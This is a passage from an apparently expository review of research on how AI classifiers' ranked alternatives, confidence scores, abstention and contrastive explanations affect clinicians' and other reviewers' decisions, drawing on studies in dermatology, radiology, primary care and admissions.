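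The displayed alternatives may not be why doctors kept their second-ranked diagnoses. A doctor's first diagnosis and the classifier's ranking both depend on the same image, so a diagnosis that a doctor holds for good reason will tend to rank high. Doctors might have kept the same diagnoses after seeing only the top answer, because the features that persuaded them were still in the image. Researchers would have to show only the top answer to a random half of the participants, then compare how often each half kept a second-ranked diagnosis, to separate the two explanations.

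The ranking may also give a doctor an excuse to keep a wrong diagnosis. In a list without scores, a diagnosis ranked second can seem plausible even if its score is only 0.09 and the top answer is five times as probable. Showing the scores beside the ranks should reduce this risk, provided they are calibrated for each label.

### Confidence and experience

In a study by Tschandl and colleagues, participants changed 14.7% of the diagnoses they had made faster than their own average and 37.5% of the others. The study counted the faster diagnoses as confident and did not ask participants how confident they were, so a diagnosis may have counted as confident partly because the lesion was easy.

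The least experienced group changed its diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, and the most experienced group in 14.7%. When the most experienced people disagreed with the classifier's top answer, they switched 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% of the time if they were not. The least experienced tended to accept a contradicting answer even when they were confident. The most experienced gained 13.4 points from seeing the probabilities when they were not confident, but had no measurable gain when they were (−0.7 points, with a margin of error of about six points).

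The researchers conclude that confident experts should ignore the support or not use it at all. The most experienced group had only 15 members, which is little evidence for such a strong recommendation. Experience also explained only about 3% of the variation in how much individuals gained (a correlation of −0.18). An expert who never looks at the ranking when confident also cannot use it to find the cases in which that confidence is misplaced.

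Experience can also make people reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct an error after a correct suggestion. Experts were more likely to change a correct first decision to a wrong one, even though the AI's suggestion had matched the first (p = 0.042 for both comparisons). Under-reliance, the usual explanation when experts gain little from a classifier, doesn't fully explain why someone would abandon an answer that the classifier had just confirmed.

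### What happens when the top answer is false

To test over-reliance, Tschandl and colleagues ran a further experiment with 155 participants. For some images the classifier had labeled correctly, they rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong label came first. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with the ordinary probabilities and fell by 6.3 points with the false ones. The false probabilities reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

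This shows that participants could not reliably spot a bad ranking, but it is weaker evidence about whether alternatives help when a classifier makes an ordinary mistake. In an ordinary mistake, the correct label often ranks second or third, which gives some support to a doctor who already favours it. If the researchers simply swapped the scores of the correct label and a random one, the correct label would usually have ended up near the bottom, giving a doctor with the correct diagnosis a reason to doubt it. However, a random wrong label should be easier to recognise as wrong than the plausible ones that classifiers usually confuse with the right answer. The first difference would make the loss larger and the second would make it smaller, so the 6.3-point loss can't be taken as the effect of an ordinary error.

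### Moves towards the more dangerous label

Participants who changed from a benign to a malignant diagnosis, or the reverse, did so on average at a malignancy probability below 25%, rather than at 50%, although nobody had told them to use a low threshold. The researchers later used 17% as the participants' effective cut-off. This is well above the 1/21 threshold in the biopsy example, but it shows that a label can influence a doctor even when it isn't the most probable one.

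Probabilities also affected treatment decisions. Eleven dermatologists and residents in Vienna reconsidered patients they had examined in person, without knowing that the patients were their own. After seeing the probabilities, they changed from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. They did not make more such changes for malignant ones. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. No comparison group reconsidered its patients without the probabilities, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

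*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) found a similar lean towards the dangerous label in a simpler task. Twelve German dermatologists, all co-authors of the paper, each labelled 100 images as melanoma or nevus. They later labelled the same images again while seeing their earlier answer and a convolutional network's label and confidence. Their average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, while the network alone was right 81.9% of the time.

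The dermatologists disagreed with the network in 37% of cases and changed their diagnosis in 43% of those, compared with about 52% in the seven-label experiment. Of all their changes, 72% were from nevus to melanoma, partly because the network classified more lesions as melanoma than the dermatologists did. Its published error rates imply that the network's diagnosis was melanoma in about 61% of the disagreements, so the dermatologists themselves had a moderate preference for changing to melanoma, the safer diagnosis.

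### Confidence scores that doctors hardly used

With two labels, there is no separate ranking to show, because the score of the top answer fixes the score of the other. The experiment by Maron and colleagues therefore tests whether a confidence score by itself helps dermatologists decide when to switch:

| | Network right, dermatologist wrong | Network wrong, dermatologist right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 27% | 10% |
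| Network's average confidence | 65.4% | 32.9% |
| Dermatologist's first confidence | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| Share in which the dermatologist switched | 46% | 39% |

The network's displayed confidence was twice as high when it was right as when it was wrong. The dermatologists' own confidence barely differed between the two situations, so the network's confidence was the better guide to whose diagnosis was right. Yet the dermatologists switched almost as often when switching was a mistake as when it was correct. They responded to the network's confidence a little, as it averaged 63.3% when they switched and 53.7% when they did not. Following it closely would have improved their accuracy much more.

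The dermatologists may have been learning to switch when they were wrong and the network was right. They switched in 39% of these cases in the first survey with support and, after receiving their results, in 52% in the second. The increase was too small to rule out chance.

In the 8% of cases in which the dermatologist and the network agreed on the wrong answer, the dermatologists almost never changed theirs, and their average confidence rose from 62.3% to 69.8%. With more than two labels, showing a close second choice might at least give doctors a reason to doubt a shared error.

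### The pull of the first diagnosis

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to one's first estimate. Researchers observed it in diagnosis long before modern image classifiers. Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed* (2003), studied 70 internal medicine residents who used Quick Medical Reference, a program that suggested diagnoses from findings the doctor entered. Each resident worked through four rare or unusual cases, listing up to 20 possible diagnoses for each, consulting the program and then revising the list. The researchers analysed 272 of these consultations.

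The residents stayed strongly anchored on their first ideas, but their lists changed in line with whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten that the program displayed. A place in the top ten was apparently enough to influence them, whereas participants in the skin-lesion experiment moved almost entirely to the top answer. The number of diagnoses each group could give probably explains this difference. Residents had room for 20 and could add one without giving anything up, but participants in the skin-lesion experiment could name only one, so they had to abandon their first diagnosis to adopt another.

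The much newer *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) shows how strongly clinicians can hold to an answer they have already recorded. In the experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An ensemble of eight convolutional networks scored each finding and placed a red flag on those with 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the output.

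The second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that had differed from the network's. Dermatologists in the two skin experiments switched about ten times as often. They gave a fresh answer to one question per image, while the radiologists had to go back through 33 completed answers. The radiologists also had reason to be sceptical, because the majority of an expert panel judged only 52% of the flagged findings to be present.

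Recording an answer first made the radiologists less likely to follow the network, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings that experts should find easiest to agree about, the results were:

| | Accuracy when the network was right | Accuracy when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Provisional answer first | 94% | 66% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%, compared with 94% for the network alone. The provisional answer reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance by amounts that nearly cancelled out. With so few radiologists, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of one percentage point.

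The radiologists seem to have reacted more to the flag than to the score. Those who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings with scores from 55% to 59%, which had no flag, and 48% of those with scores from 60% to 65%, which had one. A difference of a few points in the score can't justify that increase. In the group that answered before seeing the output, the increase was from 25% to 40%. Highlighting the top answer in red and printing the alternatives in grey would probably have a similar effect, even if the scores are nearly equal.

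The radiologists who gave a provisional answer first called the tool useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, although they did not take longer over the task. When they reported a finding that the network had not flagged, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion (6% compared with 11%). Answering first thus made them more independent of the network, but also less likely to treat a disagreement with it as a sign that they might be wrong.

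### Suggestions before the first diagnosis

Showing doctors the possible diagnoses before they form their own may help if they find it hard to abandon a first diagnosis. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 297 general practitioners in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness by requesting information over the internet. One group had no support. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses after reading why the patient had come, before asking any questions. The late group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the diagnoses that the answers to their questions had not yet ruled out.

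GPs were right 63% of the time without support, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. The early list gave about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients than no support. Only the early group's advantage over the unaided group was larger than chance would easily explain. The researchers did not report a direct test of early against late lists, so the four-point difference between them remains uncertain.

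These lists were very different from a classifier's ranking. They contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order and without scores, and had to stay on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The correct diagnosis was always on the early list, and it was always less common than the diagnosis a GP was most likely to confuse it with. The experiment therefore shows how alternatives can affect diagnosis in favourable conditions, where no answer is ranked first and the GP might otherwise settle on a more common disease.

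*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) reports a more realistic test, in which early lists were built into a medical records system. Thirty-four GPs in London each saw six patients, played by actors, with their usual software and then six others with the new version. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and consultations did not become significantly longer. The session with support always came second, but a simple training effect is unlikely because accuracy did not improve with practice within either session. The software also encouraged GPs to record symptoms during the consultation and updated the list as they did so, which may have contributed to the gain.

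More recent language models have produced gains of a similar size. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their first three in 75% of consultations with a real-time assistant and 65% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points. The study did not test giving the help later, so the result supports early help but doesn't show that the timing caused the benefit.

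*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial and the most direct recent comparison of when to show doctors a model's diagnoses. Seventy American doctors worked on difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a language model since surpassed by newer ones. It listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Twenty-seven doctors used it from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then used the model and either revised or kept their answers. For this second group, the model also compared its reasoning with theirs in writing.

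Graders scored the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps together. The doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% after the model's second opinion and 85% when they used the model from the start. The difference between the last two averages was small enough to be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who used the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

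Late advice did change doctors' minds in this trial. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the second group's cases and fell in 12. The written comparison may explain why these doctors revised their answers much more readily than the radiologists did. It showed where they and the model differed, and the form required them to decide about each answer.

But doctors who give their own answers to a language model can also anchor the model. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. Berner and colleagues had seen a related problem with Quick Medical Reference, which was more likely to display the correct diagnosis prominently to residents who were already considering it. The resulting list may look like an independent second opinion while repeating the doctor's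 first idea. An image classifier that receives only the photograph avoids this problem. With a language model, it is safer to generate the list before entering the doctor's answer, even if the doctor does not see the list until later.

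## Is it better to show low confidence or to withhold the prediction?

A system can show a doubtful prediction with a low confidence score, or it can abstain by withholding the prediction and telling the reviewer so. Abstention helps when the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the doubtful cases. If the classifier is unsure but still more accurate than the reviewer, abstention takes away useful help. In the largest of the clinical experiments described here, abstention undid most of the damage from wrong predictions, but clinicians may also have missed more diseases than they did without AI.

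### Percentages, words, colours and blanks

The scores of the two invented lesions from the first section look very different in five formats:

| Format | Nevus, either lesion | Melanoma, lesion A | Melanoma, lesion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 46% | 43% | 9% |
| Times out of 10, rounded | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Words from a radiology scale | Unlikely | Unlikely | Not present |
| Red flag at 60% or more | No flag | No flag | No flag |
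| Abstention below 50% | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The words come from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), in which radiologists recorded their own judgements on a slider. The slider has six labels, from "not present" for anything below 10% to "highly likely" for 90% or more. Such words suit a report that another doctor will read, but they would be dangerous here, because a 9% chance of melanoma would be labelled "not present" even though it is high enough to justify a biopsy. A scale of words is safe only if its boundaries match the probabilities at which the decision changes, and for melanoma that would mean a boundary near 5%.

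Colour can exaggerate small differences. The veterinary radiologists in the previous section reported far more findings just above the 60% cut-off for a red flag than just below it. With bars, readers may take the middle to mean an even chance. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians scores from 0 to 100 for three diseases, rescaled so that 50 was always the cut-off for a positive prediction. They set each cut-off so that the share of positive predictions matched the share of patients with the disease, which was 31% for pneumonia and 8% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A score of 50 therefore didn't necessarily mean a 50% probability.

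None of these formats helps if the confidence is uninformative. A language model used as a classifier can output its confidence as a number or in words, but if it gives "99.9%" for nearly every answer, replacing that with "almost certain" would not show a reviewer which answers to check.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system is even less informative, since it is the same for every case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants (about 27, judging by the published test statistics) that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time. They seem to have relied on how sure they felt. Each extra point of confidence before they saw the AI's answer lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%.

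### Confidence scores that changed trust but not accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing reviewers a confidence score for each case helped them decide when to accept the classifier's answer, but did not make their final answers more accurate.

The study's 72 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They judged whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. A machine-learning model trained on the same data did the same task. After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 more, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the model's output, and then chose between their own answer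 and the model's. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

Without the confidence score, people switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With it, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and perhaps a little less often when it was below 60%. Designers hope for this pattern, and it was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but people who saw the scores did not give measurably more accurate final answers.

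The reason is that the model was usually right when it and the participants disagreed. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the model 75%. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in any disagreement, so the side that is more accurate on a group of cases must be right in most of the disagreements in that group. The model was more accurate than the participants in all five confidence bands, including the lowest, so low confidence was never, on average, a good reason for people to keep their own answer. High confidence was a good reason to switch, but people had usually reached the same answer as the model in those cases, so there was little to gain.

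The researchers also tried to give half of the participants an advantage over the model by using one that had no access to marital status and telling them so. This made no difference to how much people trusted the model. Marital status added little accuracy, since the model was right on 83% of ordinary cases without it and 84% with it. Showing low confidence should improve decisions only when reviewers have a better answer to replace the doubtful one. Specialists may have one from their own knowledge, and a list of alternatives might supply one when there are more than two labels.

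In a condition that falls between stating low confidence and abstaining, half of the participants had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its answer. Confidence scores guided their choices just as well as they did for people who saw the answer, and accuracy was again about the same. Reviewers can apparently make sensible use of a confidence score before they know which label it refers to. A display could show the confidence first and reveal the label only on request, so that the label doesn't influence the reviewer's first look at the case. But the experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

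### Radiologists do worse with an unsure AI

Agarwal and colleagues studied professionals who did have information the AI lacked. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, to examine chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert trained on 224,316 X-rays, gave a probability for each of a range of findings. The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with or without these probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. For each finding, they gave a probability and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average judgement of five chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities around the heart.

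The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities cut the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

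The AI's gains and losses cancelled out on average. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists were more accurate with it than without it. When it gave a mid-range probability, they were less accurate than with no AI and made more wrong decisions. The AI also helped in cases where the radiologists themselves had been unsure, but hurt their performance where they had confidently ruled a finding out.

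The radiologists became less accurate when the AI was unsure, so they can't have been combining the evidence correctly. Under Bayesian updating, the standard model of rational belief, a person revises a probability by exactly as much as new evidence justifies. Someone who did this and understood the AI correctly would not become less accurate on average after seeing its prediction, whatever probability it gave, because they could ignore a prediction that added nothing.

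To find out what they did instead, the researchers fitted an equation to their answers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d \cdot \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here q is how probable the radiologist's own evidence makes the finding, and p is the probability the radiologist gives it after seeing the AI's prediction. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and judges that strength given what they have already seen in the X-ray.

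According to the best-fitting version of the equation, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight (b smaller than d), which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Automation neglect cannot explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who makes only that mistake adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but by too little. Any decision they change is one a perfect reasoner would also have changed.

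Treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence can make a radiologist too confident in a finding. Suppose that a finding is present in 10% of X-rays, and that a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%. A calibrated AI then gives 40%. This looks like strong evidence for the finding, because it is six times the starting odds (2:3 rather than 1:9). A radiologist who treats it as new evidence goes from 50% to 86%, or to 71% if they give it half weight. But the AI's estimate already takes the same shadow into account. If it reflects nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 50%, and if the AI usually gives such shadows 60%, its 40% is a reason to go lower.

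The same mistake could affect how people read a list of alternatives. A dermatologist whose own diagnosis appears second on the list may treat this as independent support, even though the classifier is responding to the same dark patch the dermatologist saw. The experiment can't test this directly because a patient can have several chest findings at once, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to one. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists updated their estimate of each finding separately. That would be a mistake with seven mutually exclusive diagnoses, where raising the probability of one means lowering the combined probability of the rest.

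Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the cheapest accurate way to divide the work, using the AI's probability to send each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI support. For most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. This supports withholding at least some predictions, but the result depends on how these radiologists used an unfamiliar tool. The researchers also found that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI support if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, which training might teach them to do. The general pattern also appears outside radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of recent experiments, found that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone.

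### Experts who barely respond to the score

The radiologists moved towards the AI's probability, but some experts may pay so little attention to a score that stating its uncertainty would hardly matter. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* on real decisions from the 2022 admissions cycle at a highly selective American university.

They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission and displayed it as a score from 1 to 10. Both used gradient-boosted decision trees and the same information about applicants, but one learned from a single year of past decisions and the other from two. The models were almost equally accurate (AUROC of 0.869 and 0.878 on past applications), yet they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. This is an example of model uncertainty, because an applicant's score depended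 on which past years the developers happened to use.

For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers did not know which model it came from. When the two scores differed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher if officers saw the higher score, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects.

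Lee and colleagues conclude that seeing one score rather than the other had little effect on the officers' decisions. The evidence is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, and a rough 95% range for the effect of showing the higher score runs from −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. At the top of that range, the higher score would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

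If the true effect is close to zero, the way the university used the score probably explains much of it. The score helped officers decide which applications to look at early, and no one was accepted or rejected because of it. Officers also had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and they were choosing a whole class with several goals in mind. A radiologist judging one X-ray has fewer reasons to disregard the AI's prediction. We also can't tell from the experiment what officers would do if they saw both scores, since a "4" next to a "7" might lead them to read an application more carefully.

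### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

Researchers who recommend abstention often assume that when a prediction is hidden, reviewers will decide as they would without the AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states, most of them hospital physicians and the rest mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of the three or none.

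Each clinician judged nine of 45 real cases, which included the patient's history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for every disease, while 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of any unreliable scores. The AI averaged the outputs of a DenseNet-121 image network and a simpler model that used the medical records. It was 75% accurate, compared with 68% for always predicting the more common answer.

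The researchers picked the unreliable predictions by hand, knowing the correct answers. They chose 28 of the 135 predictions, which were right only 10% of the time on average. The other 107 were right 91% of the time. A real system would have to guess which predictions were wrong, so it would hide some good ones and show some bad ones. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians respond to a near-ideal selector. For the 28 unreliable predictions, the results were:

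| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnosed a disease that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a disease that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treated for a disease that was absent | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Withholding the predictions restored eight of the ten percentage points of diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw wrong predictions. The effect was largest for physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who lost 21 points when they saw the wrong predictions and regained 15 when they didn't. Physicians lost six points and regained four. Hiding some predictions did not seem to reduce clinicians' trust in the others. With the reliable predictions, which both groups saw, clinicians were right 85% of the time in one group and 86% in the other,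 compared with 80% without AI.

But the mix of errors changed. Compared with no AI, clinicians who saw the message made fewer false diagnoses but missed more diseases. In relative terms, missed diagnoses rose by 18% (from 39% to 46% of the diseases present) and missed treatments by 35%. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. If a missed disease is much worse than an unnecessary treatment, as it was in the biopsy example, the result for patients can be worse even when overall accuracy is similar.

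The comparison with no AI is less reliable because clinicians always did the unaided cases first. Both groups missed more diagnoses in the later cases, 44% when the predictions were shown and 46% when they were withheld, and tiredness or haste towards the end of a 20-minute survey could explain part of the increase. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. It found that withholding the predictions halved false diagnoses and made little difference to missed ones.

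### Why silence is not neutral

Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations for the missed diagnoses but tested none of them. One is that clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the AI had found no sign of the disease. The clinicians had to correctly answer a question about the message's meaning before they could continue, but people can know what the message means and still be influenced by a missing prediction.

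Another possibility is that the displayed scores drew attention away from the missing score. If a display shows 85 for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and may seem a sufficient explanation. This could happen only when a system hides part of its output. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people spotting animals in wildlife photographs saw either the whole prediction or none of it, and withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones.

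The message may also have made cases seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with some withheld. The researchers suggest that this perceived difficulty pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. But the ratings differ by at most a tenth of a point, which seems too small to explain much.

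In a real system, a withheld prediction would often carry information about the patient, and clinicians could easily take it to mean the opposite of what it does. Suppose a classifier withholds every probability between 30% and 70%, and 8% of patients have the disease. A patient whose result is blank is then at least three times as likely as the average patient to have it. A clinician who reads the blank as "nothing found" will miss patients who need a closer look. A message such as "Pneumonia: too close to call, please assess" would be safer than a general statement that the system defers.

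A system can withhold its top answer and still show other useful information. For lesion A, a system that abstains below 50% could display nevus and melanoma as the two leading possibilities, with a note that it can't choose between them. For lesion B, it could show that no label stands out. The reviewer would have no single answer to rely on but would still know what to rule out. Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues included such a display. The clinicians' experiment shows that hiding a wrong prediction is better than presenting it as normal. It doesn't show whether hiding is better than expressing uncertainty, because no group saw the unreliable scores with a warning.

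### When hiding predictions costs more than it saves

Hospitals can't hide a classifier's wrong predictions by hand-picking them, because nobody knows the correct answers yet. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, called an auditor, to select which predictions to hide. They reported the study in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, published in the medical informatics journal *JAMIA*. Two versions of the auditor were designed to identify predictions that were likely to be wrong, and a third to identify those with high model uncertainty.

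They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One task was to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within a day, and the other was to predict at discharge who would return within 30 days. The predictions came from gradient-boosted decision trees. The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but no clinician saw a prediction. A computer simulated their reactions with two rules:

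- The clinician follows a prediction only if it says that the patient is in more danger than the clinician thought.
- The clinician always does so for patients who are elderly, take many medicines, have at least five chronic conditions or have a severe complaint, and does so 20% of the time for everyone else.

The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement, with a range for the three versions of the auditor:

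| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions lost at least half of the model's benefit at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians. It prevented most of the model's harm at discharge, where the clinicians were better, but it made them better than they were alone only at Vanderbilt. At Beth Israel, they would have done best without the model. A hospital should therefore compare its clinicians with its model on each task before deciding whether to hide any predictions.

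Hiding predictions could also be unfair. If a model is less accurate for one group of patients, an auditor might withhold its predictions for that group more often. Brown and colleagues measured fairness by averaging two gaps between groups, in the share of true cases detected and in the share of false alarms. For example, detection rates of 80% and 70% with false alarm rates of 20% and 14% would give an average gap of 8 percentage points. They added up these averages for race, age and gender.

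Hiding some predictions did not produce the feared unfairness. With the realistic model, it was often fairer than showing them all. When the model was more accurate than the clinicians, hiding some of its predictions gave results at least as fair as the clinicians' own. When the clinicians were more accurate, their own results were either fairer or not measurably different. Of the three auditors, the one that looked for uncertainty gave the fairest results in four of eight comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant in only two. Four of the eight comparisons used an artificial model that was right 95% of the time.

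The simulation used uncertainty only to choose which predictions to hide, and the simulated clinicians never saw it. It also assumed that clinicians respond to a hidden prediction as if there had been no AI, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues question. If real clinicians miss more diseases when a prediction is hidden than when there is no AI, the discharge results in the table are too optimistic. Brown and colleagues also warn that staff may learn that the system hides its doubtful predictions and stop checking the ones it shows. Those predictions could then do more harm if the patients changed over time and nobody retrained the auditor.

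## Which explanations help a reviewer compare the top answer with its rivals?

Showing lay reviewers pictures of past cases from several likely labels helps them reject a wrong top answer, but it also makes them reject more correct ones. Most other kinds of explanation have raised reviewers' trust in the classifier, or their agreement with it, without making their decisions more accurate.

One likely reason is that an explanation usually covers only the top answer. It highlights the part of the image, or lists the facts, that raised that label's score, so the reviewer sees only reasons to accept the answer. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in an earlier experiment accepted 81.5% of a classifier's wrong answers about birds when they saw example photographs of the species it had chosen. The wrong species often looked deceptively similar to the bird in question.

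### Subtracting one score from another

A contrastive explanation says why the classifier chose label P over a named rival, Q. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, draw the idea from social science. People who ask "why P?" usually have an alternative in mind and want to know why the answer was P instead.

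The calculation is simplest for a linear classifier, in which each feature $x_i$ adds a fixed weight times its value to a label's logit. Softmax divides both labels' scores by the same total, so the total cancels when one score is divided by the other:

$$\ln\frac{p_P}{p_Q} = z_P - z_Q = (b_P - b_Q) + \sum_i (w_{P,i} - w_{Q,i})\,x_i$$

Here b is a constant for each label. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the choice of P over Q, and a feature with the same weight for both labels drops out. The table gives invented contributions for lesion A from the first section, with the constants set to zero:

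| Feature | Nevus | Melanoma | Benign keratosis | Nevus minus melanoma | Nevus minus keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown pigment | 1.50 | 1.50 | −0.30 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Even outline | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Several colours | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Grey patch | 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.23 | −0.43 | 0.33 |
| Total | 2.20 | 2.13 | −0.53 | 0.07 | 2.73 |

An explanation of "nevus" alone would list the brown pigment first, since it supplies about two-thirds of the label's score. But the pigment supports melanoma just as strongly. The classifier ranks nevus higher because of the even outline, and the colours and the grey patch almost cancel that advantage, so a reviewer who sees the comparison can check the outline again. If the outline is uneven and its contribution disappears, melanoma's score is 1.13 higher, which makes it about three times as probable as nevus.

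A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. Buçinca and colleagues note that people often confuse it with a contrastive explanation, which compares two answers to the same input. The difference is less clear when the classifier has only two labels.

The explanation also depends on the rival. Brown pigment does not affect the choice between nevus and melanoma, but it is the main reason for choosing nevus over benign keratosis. Most existing methods pick as the rival the label that the model places closest to its answer. Buçinca and colleagues object that this may not be the label the person has in mind. A doctor who suspects keratosis learns little from a comparison with melanoma. But a doctor who has not thought of melanoma may need that comparison most, so a display could start with the runner-up and let the reviewer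 choose another rival.

The calculation uses logits because the gap between two probabilities also depends on the other five labels. For example, brown pigment lowers the probability of keratosis and raises the probabilities of both nevus and melanoma. This slightly widens the gap between those two probabilities, even though the pigment is not evidence for one over the other.

Deep networks have no fixed weight for each feature, so designers use methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a score. They can apply many of these methods to the difference between two logits rather than a single logit. Different methods may give different estimates.

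### Highlights for both labels

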